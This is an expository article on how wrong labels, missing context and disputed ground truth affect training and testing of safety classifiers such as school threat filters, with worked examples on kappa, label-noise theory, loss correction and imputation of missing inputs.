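# Wrong labels, missing inputs and the lack of a gold standard in training data for safety classifiers

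## What a classifier learns from, and three ways the data can fail it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. Safety classifiers are used to detect danger, for example by determining whether a scan contains a tumour, whether a shape in the road is a pedestrian, or whether a request to a chatbot asks for help with a weapon. Programmers rarely write the rules for such decisions because nobody can state them well enough. Instead, they collect examples that people or machines have already sorted and fit a program that reproduces the sorting. The class recorded for an example is its label. The label may differ from the example's true class, which is the class it actually belongs to, if one exists.

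A safety classifier might, for example, check the messages on a school's chat system for threats. Thousands of American school districts use this kind of monitoring software, as Lurye reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025).

### How training and testing use the labels

Training might start with 100,000 messages, each labelled "threat" or "safe". The classifier turns a message into numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the score if the label is "threat" and lower it if the label is "safe". After many passes through the messages, the developers choose a threshold above which the classifier raises an alert. They usually make this and similar choices using a separate set of labelled messages, called the validation set.

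A filter could do perfectly on its training messages by memorising them, so developers test it on labelled messages held out from training. They measure its sensitivity, the share of real threats it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless messages it clears. Suppose the test set has 10,000 messages, of which 20 are threats. If the filter catches 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also raises 100 false alarms among the 9,980 harmless messages, its specificity is about 99%. Despite these high scores, only 18 of its 118 alerts are real, which is fewer than one in six.

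Training pulls the scores towards the labels and testing counts agreement with the labels, so neither step uses the true classes. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, notes that the usual theory assumes correct labels at both stages, and that wrong ones can degrade the classifier and make its test results misleading. Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, adds the validation set, where wrong labels distort choices such as the threshold. A good test score does little to rule out these problems. If the same people labelled the training and test messages and made the same kinds of mistakes in both, a filter gains marks for repeating those mistakes and loses marks for avoiding them.

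Developers use a reference standard in place of the truth. This is the procedure whose result they treat as correct, such as a majority vote of three trained readers. The term comes from medicine. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Under the same guideline, a gold standard would be a reference standard without error.

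### Three messages

Label noise means differences between labels and true classes. For instance, a tired labeller might mark the message "I'll be waiting after practice and I'm bringing a knife" as "safe" when it is clearly unsafe.

A missing input is something that the decision needs and the data lack. Suppose a database holds the message "You're dead tomorrow" but not the conversation before it, in which the sender and a friend were talking about a chess match. Without that conversation, the labeller and the filter both have to guess whether the message is a threat. A real case went badly wrong in this way in August 2023. Friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. The joke triggered her school's monitoring software. She was arrested before the morning was over and spent the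 night in a jail cell, her mother told Lurye. The mother called the joke wrong and stupid, but said the context showed that it was no threat.

A student writes to a teacher, "People like you get what's coming to them." Labellers who can read the whole exchange, know the guidelines and are paying attention still disagree about whether this is a threat or a bitter remark. There may be no true label for the message. The developers can pick a reference standard, but a different reasonable choice would have given a different label.

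### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

To find out how firm their labels are, developers often have two or more people label the same messages. The raw rate of agreement can flatter them when one class is rare, since two people who both answer "safe" almost every time will agree almost every time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "threat" answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

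Suppose two judges read the same 100 messages and each labels 10 as threats, but only 5 messages are on both lists. They agree on those 5 and on 85 safe messages, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 for threats plus 0.90 × 0.90 for safe messages, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which counts as "moderate" on a widely used but fairly arbitrary scale. If each judge had labeled 50 messages as threats and they had still disagreed on 10, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how common each class was.

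### Why the defects look alike

If three labellers see the three messages without the surrounding conversation, each message may well get two votes for "threat" and one for "safe", but for different reasons. With the knife message, a labeller made a mistake. The labellers of "You're dead tomorrow" imagined different conversations, and the labellers of the message to the teacher have different ideas of what a threat is. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a similar example from hate speech, where the right label for a slur that some groups have reclaimed depends on who wrote the text. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), labellers failed to settle one Spanish sample because they could not tell what the word "monstruo" (monster) referred to, but in a table of votes this would look like a difference of opinion.

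Missing context can also produce wrong labels without any visible disagreement. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had workers from the same pool label 8,018 tweets twice, once alone and once with the preceding messages. The workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. Without context, they relied heavily on swear words. The correlation between profanity and an "abusive" label was 0.77, compared with 0.39 with context. A classifier trained on the labels made without context would largely learn to detect swearing.

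The effect is not always this large, or in this direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes an experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues on 250 Wikipedia comments, in which context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) found that 94.7% of 10,000 posts kept the same label when labellers also saw the post being answered. The effect of leaving out the conversation probably depends on the platform and on how much of the conversation labellers see.

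The most direct evidence that the defects come mixed together is in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), which re-examined the 1,070 tweets from Menini and colleagues whose label had changed between the two rounds. In 55% of them, the labellers had needed the context. Another 31% were mistakes in one round or the other, and the context didn't affect the right answer. The remaining 14% were unclear with or without the context. The percentages are rough because one of the researchers did all the sorting. The unclear tweets generally referred to events outside the conversation, so additional context might have settled some of them.

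Trained linguists have trouble with the same task. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted 2,574 disputed tweets by the cause of the dispute. The main categories were carelessness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, which includes a subtype for threats such as "U r going to jail". About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, and the most common combination was subjectivity with missing information. When a second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets, the two agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.591.

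Ordinary labelled data do not contain the information needed to tell the defects apart. One way to get it is to have people label the same messages twice. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing agreement between labellers with each labeller's agreement with themselves. Someone who gives a different answer to the same message a month later was probably guessing or careless, while someone who repeats a minority answer may hold a real minority view. Another way is to ask labellers to revisit their disagreements, as Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did in *ToxiREX* for 47 English Reddit comments. Depending on the question, all the labellers had originally given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of the comments. After they corrected their slips and accepted some of one another's answers as equally right, at least 72% of the comments were free of real dispute for each question.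 This is slow work, and there is no settled rule for it. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset built to separate errors from legitimate variation, notes that little is known about the boundary between them.

### Patterns of label noise

When the defect is a wrong label, the damage depends on which examples are mislabeled as well as how many. Under uniform noise, every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. Under class-conditional noise, the likelihood depends only on the true class, and under instance-dependent noise it depends on the example's content. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, call these "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random". These names resemble the terms for missing data but don't mean quite the same thing.

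A transition matrix records the noise as a table of probabilities: for each true class, the chance that an example receives each label. With two classes, two error rates fill the whole table. Invented figures for the filter could look like this:

| Noise | A real threat gets the label "safe" | A harmless message gets the label "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (stray clicks) | 5% | 5% |
| Class-conditional (labellers hesitate to accuse) | 30% | 1% |
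| Instance-dependent, plainly worded messages | 5% | 1% |
| Instance-dependent, messages in slang or hints | 55% | 1% |

If half of the threats are plainly worded and half are veiled, the instance-dependent labels are also wrong for 30% of threats overall. An audit that counts errors by class would therefore produce the same transition matrix as in the class-conditional case. The resulting filters would be very different, because class-conditional noise leaves most threats of every wording correctly labelled, while in the instance-dependent data most veiled threats are labelled "safe". Collecting more messages labelled in the same way would only reinforce the filter's tendency to let veiled threats through.

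Real labelling errors mostly depend on content, because people make more mistakes on hard cases. Uniform noise is generally the least harmful and least realistic kind, according to Gala, but most methods for learning from wrong labels assume the noise does not depend on content.

### Patterns of missing inputs

The statistician Donald Rubin introduced a similar classification for missing data. Suppose the preceding conversation is missing for some of the filter's messages.

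- If a server fault wiped one conversation in ten regardless of what was in it, the conversations are missing completely at random. The ones that survive are a fair sample of all of them.
- If the phone app saves conversations less often than the website, and the data show which one the sender used, they are missing at random given what is observed. Phone conversations may be ruder on average, but among phone users the lost ones resemble the saved ones.
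- If students delete conversations because they contain threats, they are missing not at random. The loss depends on the very thing that is lost, even among students who look alike in every recorded respect.

*What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) gives similar examples from medicine. Doctors measure blood pressure less often in young and healthy patients, but the records contain age and illness, so these may explain the gaps. Gaps in body mass index are harder to explain this way, because a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and is then more likely to weigh them. No test on the dataset can show that values are missing at random, because the test would need the values that nobody recorded. Researchers have to argue for it from what they know about how the data were collected.

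Abusive messages seem to disappear more often than others. When Menini and colleagues tried to retrieve the tweets in an older dataset, they could still find 55% of the non-abusive ones but only 38% of the abusive ones, perhaps because users had deleted them or Twitter had suspended the accounts. Researchers could correct for at least that difference because the older dataset included a record of which tweets were abusive, but no such record exists for a filter in use.

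### Why safety data suffer most

These problems affect classifiers of any kind, but they are worse in safety work. Harmful cases are rare, so even a low error rate among the many harmless examples can produce more false threats than there are real ones. In the test set of 10,000 messages with 20 threats, suppose that labellers wrongly call 0.5% of the harmless messages threats. That puts about 50 false threats beside the 20 real ones, and a flawless filter would appear to have a sensitivity of 29%. Software that searches for wrong labels can add to the problem by flagging correctly labelled examples of the rarer class, as Chibane and colleagues illustrate on a toy dataset. The two kinds of error also do very different kinds of harm. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts to be nonissues, Lurye found, and over 200 of the false alarms came from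 homework; the officials also credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with calling in a child for nothing, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure. Finally, labels in safety work often rest on expert judgement, with no laboratory test to settle disputes. Experts are scarce and expensive, so most examples get few expert opinions or none. For ToxiREX, Schouten and colleagues had people label just under 3,000 test comments and had a language model, GPT-4o, label the 125,000 training comments.

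## What mathematics says about learning from wrong labels

A program can learn the right rule from partly wrong labels if the errors are random enough. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved this in 1988 for uniform noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) restates their result with a short proof. Much of the later theory covers cases where one of Angluin and Laird's assumptions fails.

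### Uniform noise preserves the ranking of rules

Let n be the chance that a label is wrong, and let R be a rule's true error rate, the share of messages that it puts in the wrong class. The rule can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − n)R, or the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability n(1 − R). If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two classes. Adding the two cases gives

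disagreement rate = (1 − n)R + n(1 − R) = n + R(1 − 2n)

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and a filter has a true error rate of 5%. The filter will disagree with the labels on 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.23, or 23%, of examples. A filter with a true error rate of 10% would disagree on 26%, and a flawless one on 20%. All three look much worse than they are, but they are still ranked correctly. This holds for any share of wrong labels below one half, so a developer who picks the filter with the fewest disagreements will pick the best one, given enough data to measure the rates accurately.

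The price is in the words "enough data". Noise shrinks every gap between two rules by the factor 1 − 2n, here from 5 percentage points to 3, and smaller gaps take more examples to detect. Suppose there are H candidate rules, one of them flawless, and the developer wants a true error rate below e with a chance of failure of at most d. Any rule with a true error rate of e or more has a disagreement rate at least e(1 − 2n) above the flawless rule's. If the sample measures every rule's rate to within half of that gap, no bad rule can come out on top. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) then gives a sufficient number of examples:

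m = 2 ln(2H/d) / (e²(1 − 2n)²)

The factor 1/(1 − 2n)² is about 2.8 at n = 0.2, 25 at n = 0.4 and 100 at n = 0.45. With a million candidate rules, e = 5% and d = 1%, the formula gives a sample size of about 42,000 labels at n = 0.2 and 382,000 at n = 0.4. Laird later showed that smaller samples are enough.

The formula needs an upper limit on n, which developers can estimate from the data if one of the candidate rules is flawless. That rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of n, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is an estimate of the noise. Without a flawless candidate, this estimate also counts the best rule's mistakes as noise. In the example above, if the filter with R = 0.05 were the best candidate, the developer would estimate the noise at 23%.

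### Minimising a loss can lose the ranking

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is often impractical. Angluin and Laird showed that it is NP-hard (no fast general method is known) even for rules of the form "a threat if it contains all of these words". Training programs therefore minimise a loss, a smooth penalty that is small when the classifier gives the labelled class a high score and large when it is confident of the other class.

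The loss may not rank rules in the same way. For a given message, let a be the loss if the label is correct and b the loss if it is wrong. The average loss under uniform noise is

(1 − n)a + nb = (1 − 2n)a + n(a + b)

When the loss counts errors, one of a and b is 0 and the other is 1, so the last term is the same for every rule and the ranking does not change. With the common logarithmic loss, a + b is about 1.4 if the classifier gives the right class a score of 0.6, and about 4.6 if the score is 0.99. The noise therefore adds a penalty for confident scores, even when the classifier is right.

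Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that random label noise can make boosting fail. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adjusting one weight at a time to reduce the loss. Their theorem covers a broad family of convex losses, including those of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, in which the penalty keeps growing as a mistake becomes more confident. For any such loss and any uniform noise rate between 0 and one half, they constructed a dataset that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on noisy ones.

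The dataset has only four examples, all of them truly positive, and each has two features. One is at (1, 0), two are at (g, −g) and one is at (g, 5g), where g is a small number. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the two features and labels an example positive if the sum is above zero. Putting all the weight on the first feature classifies every example correctly. Once some copies of (1, 0) carry the wrong label, however, a large weight on the first feature makes the classifier confidently wrong on each of those copies, which adds a lot to the loss. Training reaches a lower loss by relying more on the second feature. The example at (g, 5g) pushes that feature's weight up so far that both examples at (g, −g) are classified as negative. Stopping the training early doesn't help, and neither does a fixed limit on the size of the weights. In experiments on a related problem with 10% noise,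 three boosters had average training errors between 27% and 33%.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes this result to the use of weighted sums, although people had for years summarised it as "noise defeats convex boosters". The paper introduces a booster that uses the same kind of loss and the same general procedure but can build decision trees and other flexible classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, it finds the best rule whatever the noise rate, but it fails as before when restricted to weighted sums. A classifier that can score each example separately doesn't have to trade a confident mistake on one against errors on the others. This is encouraging for flexible models, but the analysis assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it doesn't address the risk that a flexible model memorises wrong labels.

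Uniform noise can upset linear discriminant analysis as well as boosting. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two overlapping classes in proportions of 90% and 10% and flipped 30% of the labels at random. With large samples, nearest-neighbour classification (a vote among the most similar training examples) and support vector machines came close to the lowest possible error rate, 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, which describes each labelled class by its average and draws a straight boundary between the two, did not come close however much data it had. After the flips, 34% of the examples carry the rarer class's label, and about four-fifths of those belong to the common class, so the average for the rarer class is in the wrong place. Cannings and colleagues proved that the method almost always has this problem unless the two classes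 are equally common.

### Unequal error rates and rare classes

Labellers rarely make both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are threats, and that labellers mark 1% of the safe messages as threats and 10% of the threats as safe. Then 99 of the 9,900 safe messages get the label "threat", and so do 90 of the 100 real threats, so more than half of the 189 "threat" labels are wrong. Yet even with the 10 threats labelled safe, only 109 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so auditors who checked the whole dataset would find an error rate of about 1%.

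Unequal error rates in the labels can also rank filters in the wrong order. On average, a flawless filter disagrees with 109 of these labels. Missing a threat raises the chance of disagreement on that message from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 0.8 to the average count. A false alarm raises it from 0.01 to 0.99, which adds 0.98. A filter that misses 20 threats and raises no false alarms disagrees with 125 labels on average, and one that catches every threat but raises 18 false alarms disagrees with about 127. The second filter makes fewer and less dangerous mistakes, but the first gets the better score. If labellers overlooked 30% of threats, as in the class-conditional row of the earlier table, a missed threat would add only 0.4, less than half as much as a false alarm.

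The same bias appears as a shifted threshold. Call p the chance that a threat gets the label "safe", q the chance that a safe message gets the label "threat", and h the probability that a message is a threat, given its content. The probability that the message is labelled "threat" is then

(1 − p)h + q(1 − h)

A classifier that has learned the labels perfectly will output "threat" when this is above one half, that is, when h is above (½ − q)/(1 − p − q). With p = 0.30 and q = 0.01, the threshold is 0.71. The classifier would label a message with a 65% chance of being a threat as safe, and more data labelled in the same way wouldn't change that.

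### Errors that depend on content

If p and q vary from message to message, the same expression still holds for each message, and Cannings and colleagues used it to work out when the best rule for predicting labels is also the best rule for predicting true classes. Variation alone does no damage to that rule. If threats and safe messages with the same content are equally likely to be mislabelled, and that chance is always below one half, the right answer remains the more common label everywhere, even if labellers make many more mistakes on some messages than on others. The danger comes when errors run mostly in one direction. For a message that is more likely than not to be a threat, the two rules agree if

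p − q < (2h − 1)(1 − p − q)

The right-hand side is small when the message is ambiguous or the labels are very noisy, so even a small imbalance can then change the answer.

The veiled threats in the earlier table fail this test. Even one that is certainly a threat has only a 45% chance of being labeled correctly, so a filter that learns these labels perfectly will classify them all as harmless.

A better learning method cannot solve this from the labels alone. Suppose that 45% of the messages in a certain slang are labelled "threat". The slang messages might all be threats, with 55% mislabelled, or all be harmless, with 45% mislabelled, or 45% might be threats and every label correct. All three situations produce the same data, so no amount of it can distinguish them, but each calls for a different filter. Statisticians say that the true rule is not identifiable. To find out which situation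 they are in, the developers need something from outside the dataset, such as reliable labels for some of the slang messages or a defensible assumption about how labellers make mistakes.

### When someone tampers with the data

Deliberate corruption can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the attacker controls. Diochnos describes a setting in which a fraction n of the examples are chosen at random and the attacker decides whether to flip each of their labels. If one of the candidate rules is flawless, any n below one half is tolerable and the sample-size formula given above still applies. The worst the attacker can do is flip all the chosen labels, which is the same as uniform noise.

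An attacker who can replace the whole example, both input and label, is far more dangerous. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learning method can guarantee a true error rate below e if the attacker controls a fraction e/(1 + e) of the data or more. Suppose that a fraction e of all messages are of one unusual kind, and that two candidate rules differ only on whether this kind is a threat. The attacker controls a fraction n of the data and fills it with messages of the unusual kind, all wrongly labelled. Correctly labelled messages of that kind then make up (1 − n)e of the data, and wrongly labelled ones make up n. When n = e/(1 + e), the two amounts are equal, and the data look the same whichever rule is true. If a kind of message makes up 1% of all messages, an attacker who controls about 0.99% of the data can hide whether it is a threat.

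Attackers who can choose which labels to flip need less than that. In another example in Diochnos's chapter, the attacker picks regions of the input space that together hold slightly more than a fraction e of the examples, and flips just over half of the labels in each. A learner that minimises disagreements will then get all of those regions wrong, although the attacker has flipped little more than e/2 of all labels.

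### Correcting the loss

If the developers know p and q, they can undo the effect of class-conditional noise. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives two ways to do this. The simpler one weights each disagreement with a "threat" label by (1 + p − q)/2 and each disagreement with a "safe" label by (1 − p + q)/2. In the rare-class example, the weights are 0.545 and 0.455. A missed threat and a false alarm then each add 0.445 to the expected total, so the filter with 18 false alarms correctly gets a lower expected total than the one with 20 missed threats.

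The other way is to replace the loss. As before, consider one message and one score from the classifier. Let a now be the ordinary loss if the class is "threat" and b the loss if it is "safe". The aim is to find two new charges, A for messages labelled "threat" and B for messages labelled "safe", that equal the ordinary loss on average once the noise has done its work:

(1 − p)A + pB = a (if the message is really a threat)

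qA + (1 − q)B = b (if it is really safe)

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

A = ((1 − q)a − pb) / (1 − p − q)

B = ((1 − p)b − qa) / (1 − p − q)

Suppose the filter gives a message a score of 0.9 for "threat". The logarithmic loss is a = 0.105 if the message is a threat and b = 2.303 if it is not. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.01, the corrected losses are A = −0.142 and B = 2.327. If the message is a threat, its corrected loss is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, which averages 0.105, the same as the loss with a correct label.

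Natarajan and colleagues proved that a classifier trained in this way approaches the best one available as the data grow, although it never sees a clean label. On a synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. The correction gets less stable as p + q approaches 1, because both corrected losses are divided by 1 − p − q. At p + q = 1, the labels carry no information about the true class. A, the corrected loss for a message labelled "threat", also falls without limit as the message's score approaches 1, so a model flexible enough to memorise its training labels can keep lowering its loss by doing so. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters for neural networks.

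With more than two classes, the full transition matrix T replaces p and q. Its entry for true class i and label j is T(i, j). For each true class i, the sum over all labels j of T(i, j) times the corrected loss for label j must equal the ordinary loss for class i. The solution to these equations is the inverse of T multiplied by the list of ordinary losses. With two classes, this gives the formulas for A and B.

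Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and apply the matrix to the classifier's output. If the filter gives a message a 60% chance of being a threat, and p = 0.30 and q = 0.01, the probability that the message is labeled "threat" is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.42. Training compares the 0.42 with the message's label. When the filter is in use, the developers drop the matrix and use the 60%.

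### Where the transition matrix comes from

In practice, developers don't know the matrix. Natarajan and colleagues assumed known noise rates in their proofs but tuned them like any other setting in their experiments. A more direct method is to have trusted experts relabel a random sample and count the mistakes, but this is hard when the important class is rare. If 1% of messages are threats, a sample of 1,000 contains about 10, which is far too few to estimate p reliably.

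Estimating the matrix from the noisy labels themselves requires an extra assumption. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that the true noise rates are not identifiable without one, even if the noise depends only on the class. For instance, if at most 70% of the messages of any kind are labelled "threat", some kinds might always be threats, with labellers missing 30% of them, or the labels might be perfect and no kind of message is a threat more than 70% of the time.

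One popular assumption is that the data contain anchor points, examples that certainly belong to a given class. A classifier trained on the noisy labels predicts how likely each label is for such an example, and these probabilities form the row of the matrix for that class. The method requires accurate predicted probabilities and noise that doesn't depend on content. The second requirement is a serious weakness in safety work, because the examples with the most certain class tend to be the easiest to label. In the earlier table, labellers overlooked only 5% of plainly worded threats. A developer who used those as anchor points would set p = 0.05 and q = 0.01. For a veiled threat with a 45% chance of being labelled "threat", the correction would then give a probability of (0.45 − 0.01)/0.94, or about 47%, and the filter would still let it through. Another approach, which compares the labels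 of neighbouring examples, also needs assumptions about how the noise varies.

Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the log of the ratio between any two classes' probabilities is a weighted sum of features, as in logistic regression. If the noise depends only on the class and some technical conditions hold, this assumption is enough to determine the matrix. Their procedure treats the true classes as missing data and starts from a guess at the matrix and the weights. It uses the guess to calculate how likely each example is to belong to each class, given its features and label. It then re-estimates the matrix by counting examples in proportion to those probabilities, refits the weights in the same way, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so they recommend running it from several starting points.

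### Putting a ceiling on one kind of error

Zhang and colleagues needed the matrix for Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits the rate of one kind of error and minimizes the other within that limit. This problem is common in safety work. For example, a school district might require its filter to miss at most 5% of threats and otherwise raise as few false alarms as possible.

Wrong labels can make such a requirement absurd. In the rare-class example, a filter that misses at most 5% of the 189 messages labelled "threat" must flag at least 180 of them. Only 90 of the 189 are threats, so it must also flag at least 90 of the 99 safe messages with the wrong label. If the labelling errors don't depend on content, those 99 look like any other safe messages, and the filter can only meet the target by flagging about nine in ten of all safe messages. It would then raise roughly 9,000 false alarms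 in a dataset with 100 threats.

The simulations by Zhang and colleagues show the same effect in a milder form. In one of them, the training data had 5,000 examples under each of two labels, 10% of the examples under each label belonged to the other class, and the ceiling was 5%. Over 500 repetitions, these were the average error rates on the true classes:

| Method | Error with the 5% ceiling | Other error |
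|---|---|---|
| Ignore the noise | 0.6% | 62% |
| Earlier correction, given limits on the noise rates | 0.5% | 63% |
| Earlier correction, given the exact noise rates | 3.8% | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise rates estimated | 5.0% | 28% |

The earlier correction, by Yao and colleagues (2023), helped only when it had the exact noise rates, which developers rarely know. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because Yao and colleagues designed theirs to stay under the ceiling in at least 95% of repetitions, whereas with an average of 5.0%, many repetitions could have exceeded it. Zhang and colleagues prove that any excess shrinks as the amount of data grows, and say that developers who want the stricter guarantee can combine the two methods.

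That proof assumes the classes have a particular shape. When Zhang and colleagues broke the assumption by drawing data from a distribution with heavier tails, the error that was supposed to stay below 5% averaged 6.3% with 1,000 examples per label and 6.1% with 5,000. Ignoring the noise doesn't reliably keep errors under the ceiling either. In a simulation with three classes and about 7% of the labels wrong, a classifier trained as if the labels were clean had an error rate of about 16% on a class with a 12% ceiling, and increasing the training set from 5,000 to 25,000 examples made no difference.

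## Missing inputs: theory, remedies and tests

A classifier trained on perfectly labelled data can still fail when some of its inputs are missing. Suppose a hospital's warning system uses 20 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results. Few patients have all 20 on record, but the system must give every patient a score.

For a patient with a complete record, the best possible score is the probability of illness given the 20 values. For a patient with gaps, it is

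P(ill | the recorded values, and which values are missing)

The formula should include which inputs are missing, because this can help predict the outcome. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an emergency department that predicts severe brain injuries from whether patients take blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to say what they take, so an injury is more likely when that field is blank.

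Each of the 20 inputs is either recorded or missing, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible patterns (2^d for d inputs), and in principle each needs its own rule. No hospital has enough patients to learn a million rules separately, so a practical method has to share what it learns between patterns.

### Why filling in a constant can work

The simplest remedy is to fill every gap in a column with the same number, such as the column's average. Statisticians have long warned against this. If half of a dataset's blood pressure readings are missing completely at random, filling the gaps with the average of the rest halves the column's variance and lowers its correlation with every complete column by about 30%.

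A classifier only needs to give each patient the right score, and it can sometimes do so even when a column is distorted. If the average is 127.38, almost no measured patient will have exactly that value, so a flexible learner, such as a decision tree, can treat it as a code for "not measured" and learn a separate rule for patients with missing values. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, proved that constant filling can lead to the best possible predictions if the gaps are uninformative.

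Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, extended this to almost any way of filling in missing values, any number of incomplete inputs and any reason for the gaps, including values that are missing not at random. Their proof is geometric. With three inputs, each complete record is a point in space. If one value is missing and a formula calculates it from the other two, the record lands on a surface. If two are missing it lands on a curve, and if all three are missing, on a single point. Two of these surfaces usually cross only along a curve, which contains a negligible share of the records. So a learner can tell from almost any filled-in record which values were missing, and apply the right rule for that pattern. The theorem is about predicting a number, but the same argument covers sorting records into two classes.

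The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously. If an input is "yes" or "no" and the developers fill its gaps with "no", the filled-in records can't be distinguished from those where the answer really was "no". The usual solution is to make "missing" a third category. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent any rule. These two assumptions matter in practice because constant filling can turn a simple problem into a complicated one. Even if the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of d inputs, the best rule after constant filling can have 2^d separate pieces.

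### Why a good guess is not enough

Better guesses don't remove this difficulty. Both too little and too much potassium in the blood are dangerous. Suppose 5% of patients have dangerously low potassium, 5% have dangerously high potassium, and nothing else on record helps identify them. The best single guess for an unmeasured patient is the average, which is safe. Given this value, a classifier trained on complete records would estimate almost no risk, although the patient's risk is 10%.

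A correct rule would give a risk near zero to a patient whose measured value is average, and a risk of 10% to a patient whose missing value was filled in with the average. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that the best rule usually has such sudden jumps when developers fill each gap with its exact expected value. Jumps are hard to learn from limited data, especially for models that produce smooth functions.

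Multiple imputation avoids the problem by drawing several plausible values for each gap instead of one. About one draw in ten will be a dangerous potassium level, so if the developers run the classifier on every draw and average the scores, they get the correct 10%. Josse and colleagues proved that with this method, a classifier suited to complete records can predict optimally on incomplete ones. But the draws have to come from the right distribution, and when the method fails, this is usually why. If nurses skip the test for patients who look well, and nobody records how patients look, draws based on the measured patients will overstate the danger for the rest.

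### How the other remedies fail

Deleting incomplete records often wastes a lot of data. If each of 20 inputs is independently missing for 10% of patients, only 12% of patients have a complete record. A classifier trained on the remaining records also cannot score a patient with missing inputs. Catoire and colleagues point out that it can still be right for patients with complete records, whatever the reason for the gaps. It learns the risk among patients with complete records, and that risk applies to future patients with complete records if hospitals keep collecting data in the same way.

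Developers can handle incomplete records by training a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs. With enough data, this gives the best possible predictions for any kind of missingness, but rare patterns have too few examples to train a stable model. Developers can enlarge each training set by including every record that has at least the inputs the model needs. This mixes records with different patterns of missing inputs, so the predictions can be wrong when the pattern itself helps predict the outcome.

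Separate models can also have the wrong shape. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (Reyero Lobo, Ayme and colleagues, 2024) studies logistic regression with independent inputs and values missing purely at random. It proves, under some technical conditions, that if the log-odds of the class are a weighted sum of the inputs in complete records, they are not a weighted sum of the remaining inputs in records that lack an input that matters. For example, suppose the log-odds of illness are x + z, where z is 3 for half of the patients and −3 for the other half. If z is missing, the probability of illness at each x is the average of the probabilities for z = 3 and z = −3. At x = 0, 3 and 6, this average has log-odds of 0, 1.1 and 3.7, which don't lie on a straight line. A logistic model of x alone will therefore give wrong probabilities however much data it has, although here it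 would still put each patient in the more likely class.

Missingness indicators are extra inputs, one per column, that are 1 if the value was missing and 0 otherwise. Developers add them after filling the gaps, so that even a simple learner can treat filled-in values differently from real ones. Some decision trees achieve the same effect without filling the gaps. At each split, training tries sending the records with a missing value down each branch and keeps the choice that predicts best. Indicators double the number of columns, which can make some learners predict less well. They also make the classifier depend on the reasons for the gaps, which may differ at another hospital.

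### A test that doctors order for a reason

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its doctors order a test for the 200 who worry them most. Of these, 60 (30%) are ill. Of the 800 untested patients, 20 (2.5%) are ill. Knowing that a patient was tested, even without knowing the result, raises the probability of illness from the overall rate of 8% to 30%.

Now suppose the test comes back positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, whether or not the doctors were worried about them. A classifier trained in this hospital with a missingness indicator will learn the risks in the middle column. The last column shows the true risks in a hospital that has the same mix of patients but tests them all.

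| Test result | Ill in the first hospital | Ill in the hospital that tests everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54 of 68 (79%) | 72 of 164 (44%) |
| Negative | 6 of 132 (4.5%) | 8 of 836 (1.0%) |
| None | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | no such patients |

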